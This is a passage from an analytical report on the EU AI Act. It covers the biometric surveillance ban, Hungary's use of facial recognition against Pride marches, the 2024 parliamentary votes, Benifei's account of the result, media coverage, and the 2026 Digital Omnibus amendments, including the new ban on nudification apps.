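The French government did not answer the journalists before publication, but it had to answer in the National Assembly a few days later. The Assemblée nationale's *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* records the exchange. Ugo Bernalicis, a left-wing deputy, cited Disclose and quoted the note about badges, but left out the condition about extremism and terrorism. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, who had been digital minister during the negotiations, did not discuss the note or deny that France had sought exemptions. He said France had opposed parts of the law because they would have left Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools, and because national security belonged to the member states. The EU treaties support him on national security, although the EU's court has read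 that exception narrowly.

### The ban since February 2025

The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce it from that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including attending a banned march, punishable by a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The government's target was Budapest Pride. Before the June 2023 vote, Hahn had warned that some EU countries were working against democratic principles and that biometric surveillance tools were powerful.

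Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act for Benifei, said that Article 5 forbade this use, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying in Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* that it depended on whether the police identified people in real time or afterwards. Real-time use would clearly be banned, since attending a march is not comparable to any of the 16 listed crimes. The ban did not cover matching recordings later, and the Act's rule for recordings did not yet apply in 2025.

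Observers spotted facial recognition vans at the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs that year, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. The vans alone do not show when any matching took place. ECNL, which campaigns for civic freedoms, and more than 40 other organisations urged the Commission to investigate, but a year later nobody had successfully challenged the practice. Hungary had not needed the national-security exemption, and had not invoked it when Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* appeared.

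Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026. The police power to use facial recognition was still in force that June. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that six organisations asked the new government that month to repeal it and to consult the public on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reported that on 13 October parliament removed the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law that police had used to ban the marches. The facial recognition power is in a separate law.

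## How was the final vote covered, and what has become of the law?

The governments' ambassadors approved the December deal on 2 February 2024, and Parliament's two lead committees approved the text on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. In *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Baccini (2024) reported Tudorache's joke about the long December talks: "we did not deserve to suffer so much". Baccini expected the full Parliament to vote on 10 or 11 April, but it voted on 13 March.

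### The votes of March and May 2024

The Act passed by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Compared with June 2023, 24 more MEPs voted for it and 18 more against, while abstentions fell by almost half. The co-rapporteurs kept their majority despite giving up the complete ban on live facial recognition. In the debate the evening before, many MEPs praised the text and what Parliament's negotiators had won, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024).

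Supporters argued that the law would both protect people and help European companies. Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, said it would make Europe a leader in innovation based on democratic values, according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). Tudorache was more guarded. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes him calling the law "a starting point", because AI would force Europe to rethink its schools, labour markets and conduct of war.

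The main objections came from France and some start-ups, which thought the rules for large models too heavy, and from digital rights groups, which thought the exceptions for police too wide. After the vote, Breton posted "Democracy 1 - Lobby 0", which ANSA took as a reference to pressure from Paris on behalf of Mistral (*European Parliament approves world's first AI law*, 2024). The Italian government also celebrated, although Benifei said two days later that it had been among the governments that resisted the Act most.

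The Council approved the Act on 21 May. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian minister who spoke for the presidency, stressed trust, transparency and accountability, and said the technology could still flourish. EUbusiness expected publication within days (*EU gives final green light to first worldwide rules on AI*, 2024), but the EU did not publish the Act until 12 July. It came into force on 1 August.

### Benifei's account of the result

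In *Benifei*, Baccini (2024) interviewed the co-rapporteur on 15 March for the news site Eunews. Baccini first asked whether the Act could cope with high-impact models, given the new partnership between Microsoft and Mistral. Benifei answered that the rules also protected companies that build on such models and need to know the models are safe. He wondered why Mistral had asked for looser rules in the name of European developers after the negotiators had reached a deal, and suspected "other interests". He said the pressure "had no effect".

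That is true of the months after December, when the agreed duties did not change. The autumn is harder to judge. The final duties were narrower than Parliament's, but the negotiators had started to discuss a graduated version before France, Germany and Italy intervened.

Benifei's main proposal for the future was a directive on AI at work. A directive sets goals and leaves each country to write its own law, whereas a regulation like the AI Act applies directly. He thought a directive suited the subject because the EU has only limited powers over labour law. The directive could require employers to negotiate with unions over AI and cover safety and compulsory training.

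He also said Parliament had added rules to the Act that classed AI used to manage workers as high-risk, banned emotion recognition at work, and made employers tell staff about AI systems. But the Commission's 2021 draft already treated recruitment and the monitoring of workers as high-risk. The duty to inform staff is also narrower than he suggested, since it covers only high-risk systems. An employer who gives staff a chatbot for drafting emails does not have to announce it under that rule.

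When Baccini asked about costs, Benifei pointed to "sandboxes", in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision. He described them as a way for start-ups to enter the market before complying with every rule. In its press release, Parliament described them more modestly, as a place to develop AI before putting it on the market. Benifei also wanted governments to pay companies that complied early.

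He claimed a victory for Parliament on facial recognition, but admitted the result was not the total ban it had voted for. He said police could never use the terrorism exception preventively, and that an attack must have happened or be certain and imminent. But Article 5 also allows live identification to prevent a "foreseeable" attack, which is a looser test.

Benifei was less candid about the compromise in his 2025 essay on the making of the Act. He writes that Parliament "firmly" rejected the governments' requests for broad exceptions and that the bans were a minimum nobody could depart from. He says that Parliament wanted to ban biometric identification in public spaces and mentions difficult talks about how to define the exceptions, but he does not say that Parliament gave up the full ban. The essay explains his motives better. Benifei had listened to people wrongly flagged as frauds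 by welfare algorithms and to workers shut out by automated selection, and he wanted the law to deal with harms that were already happening.

### What Talking Europe broadcast that spring

*Talking Europe* had two new editions on 15 March, two days after the vote. One was an interview with David McAllister, the German chair of Parliament's foreign affairs committee, who argued for a European defence union. In the other, two MEPs discussed the rule of law in Poland and Hungary. France 24's English podcast listing has twenty editions between 1 March and 3 May 2024, and none mentions the AI Act or artificial intelligence in its title or description.

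The most likely reason is the European elections that June. Six of the eight non-interview editions belonged to "Europe votes", a series that toured the member states. The war in Ukraine and the possible return of Donald Trump took up much of the remaining time.

Still, the programme had some good opportunities to discuss the Act. Its guest on 8 March, five days before the vote, was Jean-Noël Barrot, who had just become France's minister for Europe after serving as digital minister during the negotiations. The episode's description covers Ukraine, NATO, Russian disinformation and the far right. An edition of 22 March dealt with disinformation and election meddling, and deepfakes would have been an obvious example. However, the Act could not have helped with those elections because its duty to label deepfakes was more than two years away.

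On 5 April Markus Beyrer, the head of BusinessEurope, complained of a "regulatory tsunami". His example was the due diligence directive, a separate law that makes large companies check their suppliers for human rights and environmental abuses. He called it unworkable and warned that some companies might leave markets in Asia or Africa.

The podcast listing is fairly good evidence that *Talking Europe* did not make the vote a main subject in English, though it cannot show what guests said in passing and leaves out the French version of the programme. Other broadcasters did make it a main subject. Within a week, Euronews had both co-rapporteurs on a podcast. *Meet the Europeans behind the world's first AI regulation*, by Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali, summarises that podcast.

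France 24's news output had covered the December deal between the governments and the European Parliament, as well as France's resistance, in an item dated 28 January. Guardian Nigeria's video site carried France 24's item on the European Parliament vote on the day of the vote. The two sentences of accompanying text match the opening of Parliament's press release word for word, including the claim that the Act "ensures safety and compliance with fundamental rights". A newsroom should have attributed that claim to Parliament, since nobody could yet know whether it was true.

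### The Digital Omnibus

In a 2025 essay, Benifei called putting the Act into practice the next challenge and asked for adequate resources for the authorities. Preparations were already late, as many countries had been slow to set up their authorities and the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems. These standards matter because the Act sets general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies.

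On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. When Parliament and Council agreed on it in May 2026, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented it as part of an agenda to make Europe more competitive. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

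| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for generators already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
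| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2026 |

Some of what Benifei praised in March 2024 has been postponed. Employers do not have to tell staff about high-risk systems until December 2027. The rule that police need approval to search recordings for a suspect, one of Parliament's few gains in the biometric talks, is also delayed until then. For systems that public authorities already have by that date, the deadline may be August 2030. According to the Council's announcement of 29 June 2026, countries have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, so the help for start-ups will also come later.

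Private companies with older products may be exempt for longer. A company that starts selling a program for sorting job applications in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major design changes afterwards, although most software companies would find that difficult.

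Late standards are a fair reason for a later date, but they do not explain the Omnibus's permanent changes. It removes machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules and leaves the Commission to write equivalent rules under the machinery law. It also narrows the definition of "safety component", so that AI that only assists a user or improves performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

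Arba Kokalari, who had voted against Parliament's version in 2023, was one of the two MEPs in charge of the amendments. "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," she told the chamber, according to the European Parliament's record. Three years earlier, Breton had used the same image to reject a pause in AI development. Kokalari exaggerated, since the bans and the duties for large models stayed in force. Her co-rapporteur, Michael McNamara, described the change as extending some deadlines while preserving the Act's structure. His description is closer to the text but understates the permanent changes.

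Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Act had received 100 more votes in favour. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the liberals and the groups on the right wanted more simplification. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the new ban.

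### The ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. MEPs pushed for a ban after a scandal over such images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited companies from offering AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filters and a way to report misuse.

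It also bans "deployers" from using AI for this purpose. That term excludes people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home would probably be dealt with under criminal law. Enforcement is better aimed at the company that supplied the app, since one app can have thousands of users.

After the 2024 vote, Tudorache told Euronews that the Act would keep up with technology because new risky uses "can always be added" to its list of high-risk applications, as Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali reported. But the Commission can add uses only in areas that the list already covers, and it cannot add a ban at all. Parliament and Council had to pass another law to introduce the ban, which they could do fairly quickly because the Omnibus was already under negotiation.

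On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but the operators had known since July when the ban would start.

### Talking Europe turns to competitiveness

In 2025 *Talking Europe* interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy". Tech sovereignty means being able to manage without American or Chinese suppliers. The term was not in Breton's title, which was commissioner for the internal market. Benifei's interview in February 2026 touched on Europe's need to catch up in AI, and the special edition that May was mainly about that need, whereas the spring 2023 edition had started with AI's dangers.

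The programme had already discussed competitiveness. On 19 April 2024 the former Spanish foreign minister Arancha González Laya complained there that Europe's technology markets were too fragmented. Two weeks later Enrico Letta, who had just written a report on the single market for EU leaders, called for more investment in research and innovation. When it announced the Omnibus, the Council traced the whole simplification drive to Letta's report and another by Mario Draghi. On air, however, Letta asked for small companies to be spared a different legal regime in each country, and the AI Act already gave them a single set of rules.
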